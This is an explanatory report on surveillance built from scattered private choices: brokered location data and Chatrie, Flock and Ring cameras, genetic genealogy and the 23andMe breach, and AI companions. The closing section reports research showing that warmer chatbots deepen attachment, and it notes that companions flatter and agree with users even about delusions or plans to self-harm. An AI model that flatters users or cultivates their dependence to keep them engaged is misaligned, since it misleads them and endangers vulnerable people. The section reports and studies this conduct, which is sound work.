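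Whether these purchases are constitutional is unsettled, and *Chatrie* did not decide the question. Rahbar (2022), in *Laundering Data*, argues that they violate *Carpenter*, but acknowledges that the Fourth Amendment does not regulate transactions on the open market. *End-Running Warrants*, a law review note, finds that the purchases break no existing statute and that government agencies have read *Carpenter* as not applying to such purchases. *Surveillance for Sale*, in Criminal Legal News, says the question of probable cause is replaced by whether police "have budget for the purchase order".

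Both sides can find support in Kagan's opinion. She wrote that people who do ordinary things on their phones should not be treated as giving companies private information that can be "freely passed on to the government". A purchase looks like that kind of passing on. But she also described the intrusion as happening when police *demand* the records, and a broker that sells them has received no demand. The government can add that it is only buying what any advertiser could buy. The first argument seems to reflect the harm better, since a person's movements are equally exposed whether or not the agency paid for the records, but courts may hesitate to forbid the police from doing something that everyone else may do.

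Until a court settles this, *Chatrie* may make buying location data more attractive. Before June 2026, an agency could argue that it needed no warrant to compel a few hours of phone location data. It can no longer argue that, but it can still buy from a broker on the same terms as before. Swire described a similar pattern under the Privacy Act, as agencies came to rely on databases that companies had assembled.

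The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed this gap. A bipartisan majority of the House passed it in the previous Congress, according to a letter from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, but it did not become law. Two bills introduced in 2026 take up the idea. Title II of the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the narrower SAFE Act, from Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Durbin, would also close what its supporters call the data broker loophole.

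Both bills are tied to a fight over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, and reformers hoped to make limits on domestic surveillance a condition of renewing it. Congress let it lapse on 12 June 2026. But according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection has continued under a one-year certification that a court approved in March, so the lapse put less pressure on the government than it might have. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes a push by two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, to renew it before the new Congress arrives, over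 the objections of privacy advocates. In early December, federal agencies could still buy location data without a warrant.

The public also knows little about how much they buy. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data, including some spending figures. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to require similar disclosure from federal law enforcement.

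### The case for still fearing the state most

Someone who worries mainly about government could read this history as support for that worry. Google persuaded 500 million people to carry a tracker that reported to it, and the police then asked Google for the records. No agency could have persuaded that many people to carry a tracker that reported to the police. On this view, people's willingness to use a product is no reason to relax the rules on the state, because every popular product may add to what the state can search.

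The *Chatrie* record also supports this, though less obviously. The first step of the search in Midlothian covered one hour and a 150-metre circle because a warrant set those limits. Kagan pointed out that if looking at the data were not a search, no warrant would limit what police could demand. They could ask about a gun show or a political rally. Google might object, as it did when officers wanted more data on all 19 people, but another company would not have to.

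The cost of surveillance also used to give people some protection. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, Alito wrote that following someone for a long time had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Phone records removed most of that cost, and AI is reducing the cost of analysing those records. A broker's files on millions of phones are much more useful to an agency that doesn't need an analyst to read them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns that AI tools can analyse brokered data in bulk, without suspicion of anyone in particular, and says the Department of Homeland Security has spent millions of dollars on AI for immigration enforcement.

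This is a good argument for keeping limits on the state and extending them to its purchases of data, but a weaker argument for limiting only the state. In 2008 Zittrain imagined strangers searching pooled photographs to learn who had stood near a Planned Parenthood clinic. Engadget reports that anti-abortion groups have since used location data to target people visiting the organisation's clinics. No government agency was involved, so the Fourth Amendment did not apply, and a ban on government purchases would not have prevented it.

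Other laws can reach the companies that collect the data. In early June 2026, a few weeks before *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon. The companies had sold access to customers' locations without telling them, according to *location data*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Bode, Cushing and Masnick. Such fines protect customers from private buyers and also help limit government purchases, since an agency cannot buy records that phone companies have stopped selling.

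## Doorbell cameras and license plate readers

A doorbell camera records visitors, neighbours and delivery drivers as well as the household that owns it, and an automated license plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs every passing car. Much of the harm from both therefore falls on bystanders, who, unlike the people in Google's location store, did not switch the tracking on. Ring, which Amazon bought in 2018, sells doorbell cameras to households. Flock Safety sells plate readers to police departments, businesses and neighbourhood associations. Fortune (2026) reported that Flock was active in more than 5,000 American cities.

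Flock doesn't fit the term "dispersed adoption" neatly, because its customers include police departments, which are part of the state. Each department buys cameras for its own town and not for a national plan, though Flock had good reason to want the cameras connected. The company began by selling to wealthy homeowners and only later invited the police, according to Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025). In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow* (2026), Marlow told the Senate on behalf of the ACLU that a national network "crept up on us slowly and silently" because companies mostly sold the readers to departments one at a time. By then Flock was collecting more than 20 billion plate scans a month. Marlow also blamed venture capital, whose investors needed the business to become very large.

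### From one pole to a national search

De Dora and Villegas Bravo (2026), in *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance*, explain how Flock makes thousands of separate purchases work as one system:

1. The camera photographs a car and uploads the picture to Flock's cloud storage.
2. Software notes the make, model, colour and any distinguishing features, such as a bike rack or a bumper sticker. An officer who doesn't know the plate number can type "red pick up truck" instead.
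3. The customer decides which other agencies may search its data. Flock says that customers own their data and that no single national database exists.
4. An officer in another town enters a plate, and the search covers every camera whose owner shares data with that officer's department.

Customers can easily lose control at the third step. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes a council meeting in Gig Harbor, Washington, where a member had heard that the city of Puyallup belonged to 593 networks. The member asked what would keep Gig Harbor's data from reaching all of those networks if it shared with Puyallup. In Syracuse, New York, councillors learned that police around the country had searched the city's data 4.4 million times.

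Some buyers don't know how the sharing works. In March 2026 a resident of Williamsburg, Virginia, asked the police at the College of William & Mary about it, and the chief passed the question on to Flock. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) found that a Flock vice president replied with scripted questions and answers for the chief to forward, none of which directly addressed the resident's question. Drivers who have no contract with Flock are even less likely to find out.

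Ring leaves more decisions to the camera's owner. Through a programme called Community Requests, police ask for footage that might help an active investigation, and owners choose whether to send particular videos. A Flock customer can instead choose its sharing settings once, and they apply to every car that passes afterwards.

In October 2025 Ring and Flock announced that they would connect Flock to Community Requests. On 8 February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl. The feature uses participating doorbells to look for a lost dog, and many viewers thought of the same cameras looking for a person. Four days later Ring cancelled the Flock deal, saying it would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", as quoted in KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026). The Associated Press' *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe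 partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) pointed out that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock and that Ring did not mention the advertisement. Given the timing, the backlash is still the most likely cause. The connection had never gone live, so the cancellation did not remove anything the police already had.

### What the cameras do about crime

Owners buy these cameras mainly to prevent crime or help solve it, but there is less evidence that they work than you would expect from their sales. The best-known figure for doorbells comes from Ring itself, which reported that burglaries fell 55% in a Los Angeles neighbourhood after it and the police fitted doorbells to some homes there in 2015. Mark Harris checked this claim against public crime data for MIT Technology Review in 2018 and found little to support it.

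Research on closed-circuit cameras in general is more encouraging. In 2019 the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was strongest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Many of the cameras studied were in public schemes, some with staff watching the screens, so the figure may not apply to a doorbell camera whose owner only glances at alerts.

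Plate readers are better suited to car theft, because the camera recognises the stolen object itself. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders can point to studies suggesting that plate readers reduce car theft. An older randomised trial in Virginia, published by Cynthia Lum and colleagues in 2011, found no significant fall in crime when officers patrolled high-crime spots with readers on their cars. That trial used a handful of mobile devices, so it can't show what a dense fixed network does. Police also credit Flock with finding missing children and violent suspects. Some of these successes are surely real, but a list of them doesn't show how many cases the police would have solved anyway.

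The cameras also produce false leads. Flock puts their accuracy at 96%. If that held for all 20 billion monthly scans, about 800 million would be wrong, though most of these errors would match nothing the police were looking for. An accurate picture can also mislead. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, told senators that police wrongly arrested her over a fatal hit-and-run. A Flock camera had photographed her car three miles from the crash, according to Figueroa (2026), in *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network*.

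License plate readers can provide much of their benefit against car theft without keeping a record of everybody's movements. They can compare each plate with a list of stolen cars and immediately delete any that don't match. Keeping the other plates helps with crimes discovered later, such as a murder discovered after a week, but it also creates a database that others can search.

### Ring's customers and the people they film

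The main federal case against Ring concerned its own customers. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to every customer's videos. One employee watched thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women, picking out devices with names like "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, a supervisor at first told her it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring also neglected basic protection against password guessing, and between January 2019 and March 2020 attackers compromised the accounts of more than 55,000 American customers. Some attackers used the cameras' speakers to taunt children in their bedrooms.

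Ring settled for $5.8 million and agreed to strengthen its security and delete certain early videos, along with the face data and algorithms it had derived from them. The FTC later sent customers 117,044 payments of about $48 each. Passers-by may have gained a little from the deletions, but they received no refund. The charges concerned privacy promises that Ring had made to camera buyers but not to passers-by.

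A newer feature, Familiar Faces, raises the bystander's problem more directly. It lets an owner name regular visitors so that the doorbell can announce who is at the door. Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, reported in June on a class action over the feature and noted that it can store the facial biometrics of anyone who enters the camera's view. The owner chooses to switch it on, but a courier who has to deliver a parcel there cannot avoid it. Senator Edward Markey had already urged Ring several times not to put face recognition in its doorbells.

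Some laws do protect visitors. When Ring launched Familiar Faces in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, because of their biometric privacy laws, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. These laws made one company unwilling to offer the feature there, without requiring anyone to inspect porches.

### Searches that the town never asked for

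The plate reader network lets officials far from the town that bought the cameras search data about bystanders. In May 2025 Stanley and others learned that local officers were running national Flock searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Evanston, Illinois, found at least seven ICE searches of its data, though state law bans sharing it with the agency. Richmond, Virginia, had agreed to share its data with the federal firearms bureau, which then ran immigration searches without telling the city.

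Federal agencies also had direct access for a time. Senator Ron Wyden wrote in a letter quoted by Techdirt that Flock had confirmed a 2025 pilot in which Customs and Border Protection ran about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations about 175. Flock admitted that it had "inaccurately informed" customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and blamed internal miscommunication. The searches were few, but the cities that owned the data had based their decisions about sharing it on a false statement.

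Another search in May 2025 was for one woman in Texas who had ended a pregnancy. It covered 83,000 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) recounts that the sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. But the Texas Observer reports that an affidavit obtained by the EFF showed deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus". Voters in Washington and Illinois had no say in how a Texas department used cameras in their states. Tokson also cites numerous reports of officers using plate readers to stalk women.

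Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had said years earlier that the company gives customers "the tools to decide". Stanley answers that a town has no such tools once its data is open to the whole country. Flock has since promised Oregon that its software will look for terms related to abortion and immigration in the reasons officers enter. Wyden called this protection meaningless, because an officer can type "investigation" instead.

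The one decision left to towns is whether to keep the cameras. Evanston cut off out-of-state access, and Richmond cut off the firearms bureau. Denver's council unanimously rejected a new contract, and Austin gave up more than 540 readers from Flock and a rival, Axon. De Dora and Villegas Bravo count more than 130 cities that have ended Flock contracts, while Tokson counts more than 80 that cancelled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers. Gioino (2026) linked the wave of terminations to the Super Bowl advertisement. The ad may have sped up the terminations, but Austin and Denver had acted the previous year, and Stanley attributed the growing opposition largely to immigration enforcement.

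Even the higher count is less than 3% of the cities where Fortune found Flock operating. A city that leaves removes its own cameras from the network, but cameras in other towns can still record its residents when they drive through. Flock has cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, which affects far more drivers than one city's departure does. However, police can export the data and keep it longer.

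### Whether police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment can limit these searches no matter who bought the cameras. In May 2026 a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, noticed a car with California plates and looked it up in Flock. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he had seen the driver, Melisa Kyle, change lanes without signalling. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) says he had seen no violation when he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search. Flock returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings in several states. The deputy stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

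On 1 October Judge Sara Hill ruled that the warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional and excluded the evidence. She relied heavily on *Chatrie*, the June decision on phone location. The government made the usual argument that anyone can see a car on a public road. Hill replied that phones "also move in public places where people can see you in plain view".

Most judges have ruled the other way. A day later a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's plate readers under the state constitution. In January a federal court had ruled for Norfolk in *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026) because the city's cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements, though the judge warned that the outcome could change as cameras multiply. That case is now before the Fourth Circuit. In late November Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and said that a court "may not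 speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities". Reason's description of challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful fits the record so far better than Tokson's view that the recent rulings are a turn against warrantless searches.

The figures partly support Lewis. Fifty sightings in a month is fewer than two a day, while the phone records in *Carpenter* gave about 101 locations a day. Even so few sightings can reveal a good deal if they include one outside a clinic every Tuesday, and the deputy thought these were enough to question a stranger about her travels.

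A more serious problem with the Norfolk ruling is that the court asked what one city's cameras could record. The Tulsa deputy used cameras in several states, most of which his own county can't have bought. If courts judge each buyer separately, nearly every buyer will pass, because no single town's cameras track a driver far. The harm comes from searching across all of them, so a court measuring it has to look at everything the officer could search.

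Congress has begun to look at the network as a whole. On 23 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on Flock, and Langley declined to testify. A lawyer from the Institute for Justice, which is also suing Norfolk, asked lawmakers to require warrants for historical location data in most cases and to limit sharing and storage. He said these rules would not stop police from finding a missing child or a stolen car. Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026) describes four House bills. One would bar federal agencies from buying or running such systems, and another would require a warrant when federal officials use data from local Flock cameras, except in emergencies. The other two rely on withholding federal money, and one of them would make states ban most plate readers in return for transport funds. All four bills are aimed at governments, and only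 the state ban seems like it might affect a homeowners' association.

A spokesperson for Verkada, one of Flock's competitors, told Roll Call that Verkada has no national network and that customers can see only data from their own systems. If so, a company can sell security cameras without linking different customers' systems. A rule requiring sellers to make this the default would address the pooling of data while letting each town keep its cameras.

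### When a householder breaks data protection law

European law is meant to apply to individual camera owners. The GDPR's household exemption covers only a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book or filming a birthday party. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same exemption, then part of an earlier directive, in *Ryneš*, a Czech case decided in December 2014.

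František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after unknown people had attacked his family and home for several years. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them complained about the camera, and the Czech data protection office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people in the street without their consent.

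The court read the exemption narrowly. A camera that covers a public space, even partly, points outwards from its owner's private setting, so using it isn't a *purely* household activity. Such a camera can still be legal. The court added that an owner may have a legitimate interest in protecting his property, health and family, which national authorities must weigh against the rights of the people he films. But the ruling made the householder responsible for data protection in much the same way as a company. He needs a lawful reason for recording, has to tell people about it, and may have to give a neighbour a copy of the footage that shows her. Zittrain feared that these burdens would overwhelm a private person.

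The English case *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021) tested how that works between neighbours. Mary Fairhurst sued Jon Woodard over several security devices, including a Ring doorbell, and a judge at Oxford County Court found that he had breached data protection law and harassed her. The judge accepted the doorbell's video, since it would catch Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked by. She objected much more to the sound, because the microphones could pick up conversations well beyond the range of the picture, and Woodard could have deterred burglars with something less intrusive.

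The law can therefore reach a single household, and the court sensibly distinguished between picture and sound. But this took a bitter dispute and a civil trial, and a county court's ruling does not bind other courts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, has told people worried about a neighbour's camera that it is unlikely to consider enforcement against a home user fair or balanced. So a neighbour must usually persuade the owner or sue. Someone who walks down the street once will do neither, and probably won't know whose camera recorded her.

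The long-range microphone troubled the judge more than any other part of Woodard's system, and the manufacturer could change it. Shipping doorbells with the microphone switched off would protect people outside every house that installed one, and owners would not each have to work out how far away a conversation has to be before recording it becomes unlawful.

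## Consumer DNA databases

A DNA test reveals something about everyone related to the person who takes it. Companies such as 23andMe and AncestryDNA sell tests to people who are curious about their ancestry or health, but a customer can consent only for herself. Her relatives are exposed too, and unlike people who pass a doorbell camera, they can't avoid it by taking another route. Researchers can also estimate how many customers' DNA it takes to expose nearly everyone else.

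### How police find someone who never took a test

In April 2018 California police arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, as the Golden State Killer, who had committed a series of murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had the killer's DNA but no name to go with it. Police DNA databases can find the same person, or sometimes a close relative such as a brother. Genealogy websites, where people compare test results to look for lost family, can find much more distant relatives. *Developments in forensic DNA analysis* and BuzzFeed News describe the method, which works roughly like this:

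1. A laboratory reads the crime scene DNA at hundreds of thousands of points where people commonly differ, as a consumer test does.
2. Investigators upload the result to a site such as GEDmatch, which lists users who share long stretches of identical DNA with the unknown person.
3. The amount of shared DNA suggests how closely they are related.
4. A genealogist traces the match's family back to a common ancestor and then down to living descendants, looking for someone of the right age, sex and location.
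5. Police obtain that person's own DNA and compare it with the crime scene sample.

The third step is imprecise. Second cousins share about 229 centimorgans (a unit of genetic length) on average, but *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*, a review of the method, gives a range of 41 to 592, which overlaps with the ranges for many other relationships. The last step guards against mistakes, since the genealogy only provides a lead.

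According to BuzzFeed News, the relative who led investigators to DeAngelo was a third cousin, who shared a great-great-grandparent with him. Few people could name all their third cousins, let alone ask them not to take a DNA test. DeAngelo pleaded guilty in 2020, and it would be hard to argue that he deserved to stay hidden, but the same search would work on anyone who left DNA behind.

### How few people have to take part

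*Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) used genomic data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer tests. It projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Yaniv Erlich was then chief science officer of the testing company MyHeritage.

The database would not have to grow much to include a relative of almost everyone. The team calculated that a database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population. About 3 million profiles would be enough to do this for more than 90% of Americans of European descent, Medical Xpress (2018) reported. With about 5% coverage, the nearest match for nearly all of them would be a second cousin.

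A simple formula shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose a share *r* of the population is in the database, and a person has *n* relatives close enough for the site to detect. Each relative has a 1 − r chance of being absent, so the chance that all are absent is (1 − r)^n, and the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With r = 0.02 and n = 200, that is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%.

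| Share of the population in the database | Chance of a match with 100 detectable relatives | Chance of a match with 200 detectable relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 63% | 87% |
| 2% | 87% | 98% |

Two hundred relatives is only an illustration. Erlich and colleagues estimated a match rate of just over 90% at 2% coverage, which would imply about 115 relatives.

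The formula counts only the relatives of the person being searched for, so her own refusal to take a test has no effect on the chance of a match. At 2% coverage, if one of her 200 relatives refuses to take a test, the chance falls by less than 0.05 percentage points. To bring it below 50%, 166 of them would have to refuse.

The formula assumes that relatives decide independently whether to take a test. This isn't quite true, because people give tests to one another as presents and talk about the results. Customers are therefore clustered in certain families, which makes a match less likely for the same total number of customers. In an extreme case where 4% of people in half of all families take tests and nobody in the other half does, the overall share is still 2%, but the average chance of a match drops from 98% to about 50%.

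The number of detectable relatives also varies by population. Henn, Hon and colleagues (2012) compared 121 populations in *Cryptic Distant Relatives Are Common in Both Isolated and Cosmopolitan Genetic Samples*. They found that the average amount of DNA people share within groups such as Finns or Ashkenazi Jews differs by several orders of magnitude from the average across a continent's population. Erlich's figures for people of European descent therefore don't apply to everyone else.

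Identifying a person from a match also takes much more work. To show that the whole process could work, Erlich's team uploaded an anonymous woman's data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public research collection, to GEDmatch in the format of a consumer test. The site found two distant cousins, one in North Dakota and one in Wyoming. The researchers worked out the cousins' common ancestors, traced hundreds of descendants and identified the woman in a day. But CeCe Moore, a genealogist at Parabon NanoLabs, told Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* that the cousins' existing family trees had given the team "a significant head start". Adoptions, aliases and mistaken paternity often spoil real searches.

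Parabon sells this kind of search, so it has a reason to stress how much skill it takes, but later estimates support Moore. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* reports that working from a third cousin may mean investigating more than 150 people and can take more than 100 hours. Advanced DNA testing costs $20,000 to $60,000 a case, according to Forensic's *Carmen’s Law Opens New Funding Path for Indiana Cold Cases*. The expense probably does more than any rule to keep police from using the method for petty theft. That restraint may not last. In July 2026, Indiana began letting nonprofits raise private money for cold-case testing.

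### Why people give the data away

The formula doesn't explain why people share their data so readily. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) offers an economic explanation that applies to any data in which people resemble one another. When one person shares her data, she also reveals something about others, who then have less left to protect.

Their simplest example has two people and a platform that wants to buy their data. If the two are identical twins, Anna and Beth, either one's DNA reveals almost everything about the other's. The platform would pay up to 1 for full information about each twin. Anna values her privacy at 0.5 and Beth values hers at 3. If their data were unrelated, Anna would sell and Beth would refuse, which would be best for everyone.

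But once Anna sells, the platform already knows nearly everything about Beth, so Beth has almost no privacy left to protect and will accept a price near zero. Her sale also exposes Anna, who can no longer hold out for 0.5. The platform gets both twins' data for almost nothing. It gains information worth about 2, while the twins lose privacy worth 3.5, so the platform and the twins are together 1.5 worse off than if neither twin had sold.

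Beth's low price is therefore weak evidence of how much she values privacy. The surveys in section 1 found that people who worry about their data often hand it over anyway. One common explanation is that they don't worry very much, but on the economists' account, they may worry a great deal and still see no point in withholding it.

In the model, the sale would be efficient if Beth valued her privacy at less than 1, though the platform would still take most of the gain. Sharing does harm when people who care little about privacy expose people who care a lot. Competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse.

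DNA testing fits the model imperfectly. Customers usually pay the company instead of being paid, and many want their relatives to find them. An adoptee may meet a birth parent because a cousin took a test. A third cousin who never took one is worse off than Beth, because nobody offers her any payment.

The economists' remedies also suit DNA less well than other data. A tax tailored to the harm each person's data does to others would work in theory, but they consider it impractical. They prefer that an intermediary remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about other people. That might work for shopping records, but a genealogy site needs the DNA a customer shares with relatives to find them.

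### 611 accounts and 155,592 people

In 2023 a breach at 23andMe exposed customers through their relatives' accounts. The company had about 14.9 million customers, and its optional DNA Relatives feature let each participant see up to 1,500 or 5,000 genetic relatives, depending on the subscription. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, from the end of April 2023 an attacker tried passwords stolen from other websites, got into accounts whose owners had reused them, and copied the profiles that each account could see.

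In Britain, the attacker who breached 23andMe broke into 611 accounts and obtained data on 155,592 customers, about 255 for every account. Worldwide, the breach exposed 6.9 million customers, nearly half of the company's total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for US$6M* (2026). Strong passwords would not have protected most of them, because they had agreed to let genetic relatives see their information and the attacker had logged in to a relative's account.

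In Britain the attacker saw the raw genetic data of only two customers and the health reports of 320, so reports that the breach exposed "genetic" data need some qualification. The other customers' profiles contained names, predicted relationships, ancestry and sometimes a location or year of birth. This information was still sensitive. One file offered online was labelled "Ashkenazi DNA Data of Celebrities" and another "Chinese Ancestry", and some customers told the regulator they feared somebody would use the data to target ethnic groups.

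Here the intermediary, 23andMe, could have prevented most of the harm. It did not require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, until after the breach. It also missed warnings, including a message in August 2023 from someone claiming to have data on more than 10 million customers. Staff thought a posted image looked genuine, but closed the case a week later because it "looks to have been a hoax". The attacker was still copying profiles in September.

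The regulator first proposed a fine of £4.59 million, then cut it to £2.31 million because of 23andMe's failing finances. In the United States, Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026) reported that a judge approved the payout in July 2026. Divided equally among everyone exposed, it would be less than $7 each. Maundrill (2026), in *23andMe Faces New Security Mandates in $18m Data Breach Settlement*, reported a separate agreement with 42 attorneys general that also required better data protection.

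### A database for sale

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. The TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, bought the customers' genetic data and stored saliva (Smalley, 2026, *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings*). Customers had sent their saliva to one company, sometimes years earlier, and had little control over who would end up with it, though those who trusted Wojcicki may not have minded.

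California's settlement, which still needed the bankruptcy court's approval in October 2026, preserves customers' right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed. This helps a customer who dislikes the new owner, but her relatives' profiles still reveal information about her. A relative who never took a test has no account to delete.

### What opt-in rules and search laws changed

GEDmatch now lets police compare a crime scene profile only with those of users who have agreed to it. In an example from the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search*, a site has five million users, but police can search only the 100,000 who have consented.

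An opt-in rule lowers *r* in the formula. For a database that covers 2% of the population and a person with 200 detectable relatives, the chance of a match falls from 98% to 87% if half the users opt in, and to 33% if only a tenth do. An opt-in rule can therefore protect many people who never took a test, but only if most users decline, and the person police are looking for still has no say in what those users choose.

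State laws add limits on the police. Maryland and Montana passed the first laws on these searches in May 2021, and Utah and Florida followed in 2023 (ISHI News, 2023). *A Critical Eye Toward Commercial DNA Database Criminal Procedures* notes that Democrats sponsored Maryland's law and Republicans sponsored Montana's and Utah's. It says legislators saw a need for these laws because, under the third-party doctrine, a testing company could plausibly hand over customers' data without violating anyone's constitutional rights. *Chatrie* has since weakened that argument where police demand a company's records, but it may not protect customers when police simply upload a profile and read the list of matches, as any user can.

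Under Maryland's law, police need a judge's permission before they start, and must first have searched the national police DNA database without success. They may upload the profile only to sites whose users have consented to such comparisons. If they want a sample from a relative who isn't a suspect, they must normally obtain written consent, record it on audio or video, and explain that the relative can refuse. If the relative refuses, police may not collect the sample secretly. A judge can allow secret collection if asking would endanger the investigation, but police must report back every 30 days and stop after six months unless they show good cause to continue.

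Montana's law recognises the relatives' problem more directly, but it protects customers less than their relatives. Police generally need a warrant unless the customer whose data they want has waived her right to privacy. The law doesn't explain what counts as a waiver, and EFF worries that this exception could leave customers with little protection. The exception doesn't apply to searches for a customer's relatives. EFF approves of this because people can't waive their rights in DNA that somebody else uploaded.

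These central-actor rules address the pooling that led police to DeAngelo. They don't restrict searches by others, such as Erlich's team, which identified the woman in the 1000 Genomes Project, or the person who copied 23andMe's profiles. A genealogy site could block searches like the team's by accepting only files that a testing company has certified as coming from its own customers. That rule would have blocked the team's homemade file and required police to ask the site for access. To prevent copying like that at 23andMe, a testing company can show each account fewer relatives. When an account shows 5,000 relatives, one reused password exposes all of them.

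## AI companions

An *AI companion* is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended it for that. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of characters. The makers usually earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they tend to gain when people stay longer. Most of the harm that worries lawmakers falls on the users themselves, whereas a DNA customer exposes relatives who never bought a test. Many users like their AI companions and would be upset to lose them.

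### Who uses them

Estimates of companion use vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used an app designed for companionship.

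American teenagers report much more use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 national survey in which roughly three-quarters of them had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

Counting messages gives a much lower figure than surveying users does. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. The figures can both be right, because someone who confides in ChatGPT once a month counts as a user in a survey but adds almost nothing to the message count.

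*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users can therefore miss serious problems among a few of them.

### How companions hold people's attention

Kirk and colleagues measured the effect of simulated affection by varying its strength in a language model. They trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that makes the model's replies warmer and more personal when added to its internal activity. Adding the full vector made the model joke, express emotions and tell users about itself, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each of the 2,028 adults in the study talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

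In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the month, users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they finished with a wish for future AI companionship that was also about 6 points stronger. A moderately warm model, at half the full dose of warmth, produced the strongest attachment. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the same warmth scale, and models had been getting warmer since 2023.

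Kirk and colleagues let some of the models draw on earlier chats. Users clearly noticed, but memory made little difference to their attachment and none to their wellbeing. Warm models without memory still struck people as more personalised than cold ones. Privacy may be a better reason than attachment to limit memory, because memory requires a store of private conversations.

Companions also tend to agree with their users. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate flattery highly. Those ratings usually come from single short conversations, where a warm model is most appealing. Agreement is pleasant for a user complaining about his boss, but it can be dangerous when a user describes a delusion or a plan to hurt himself.

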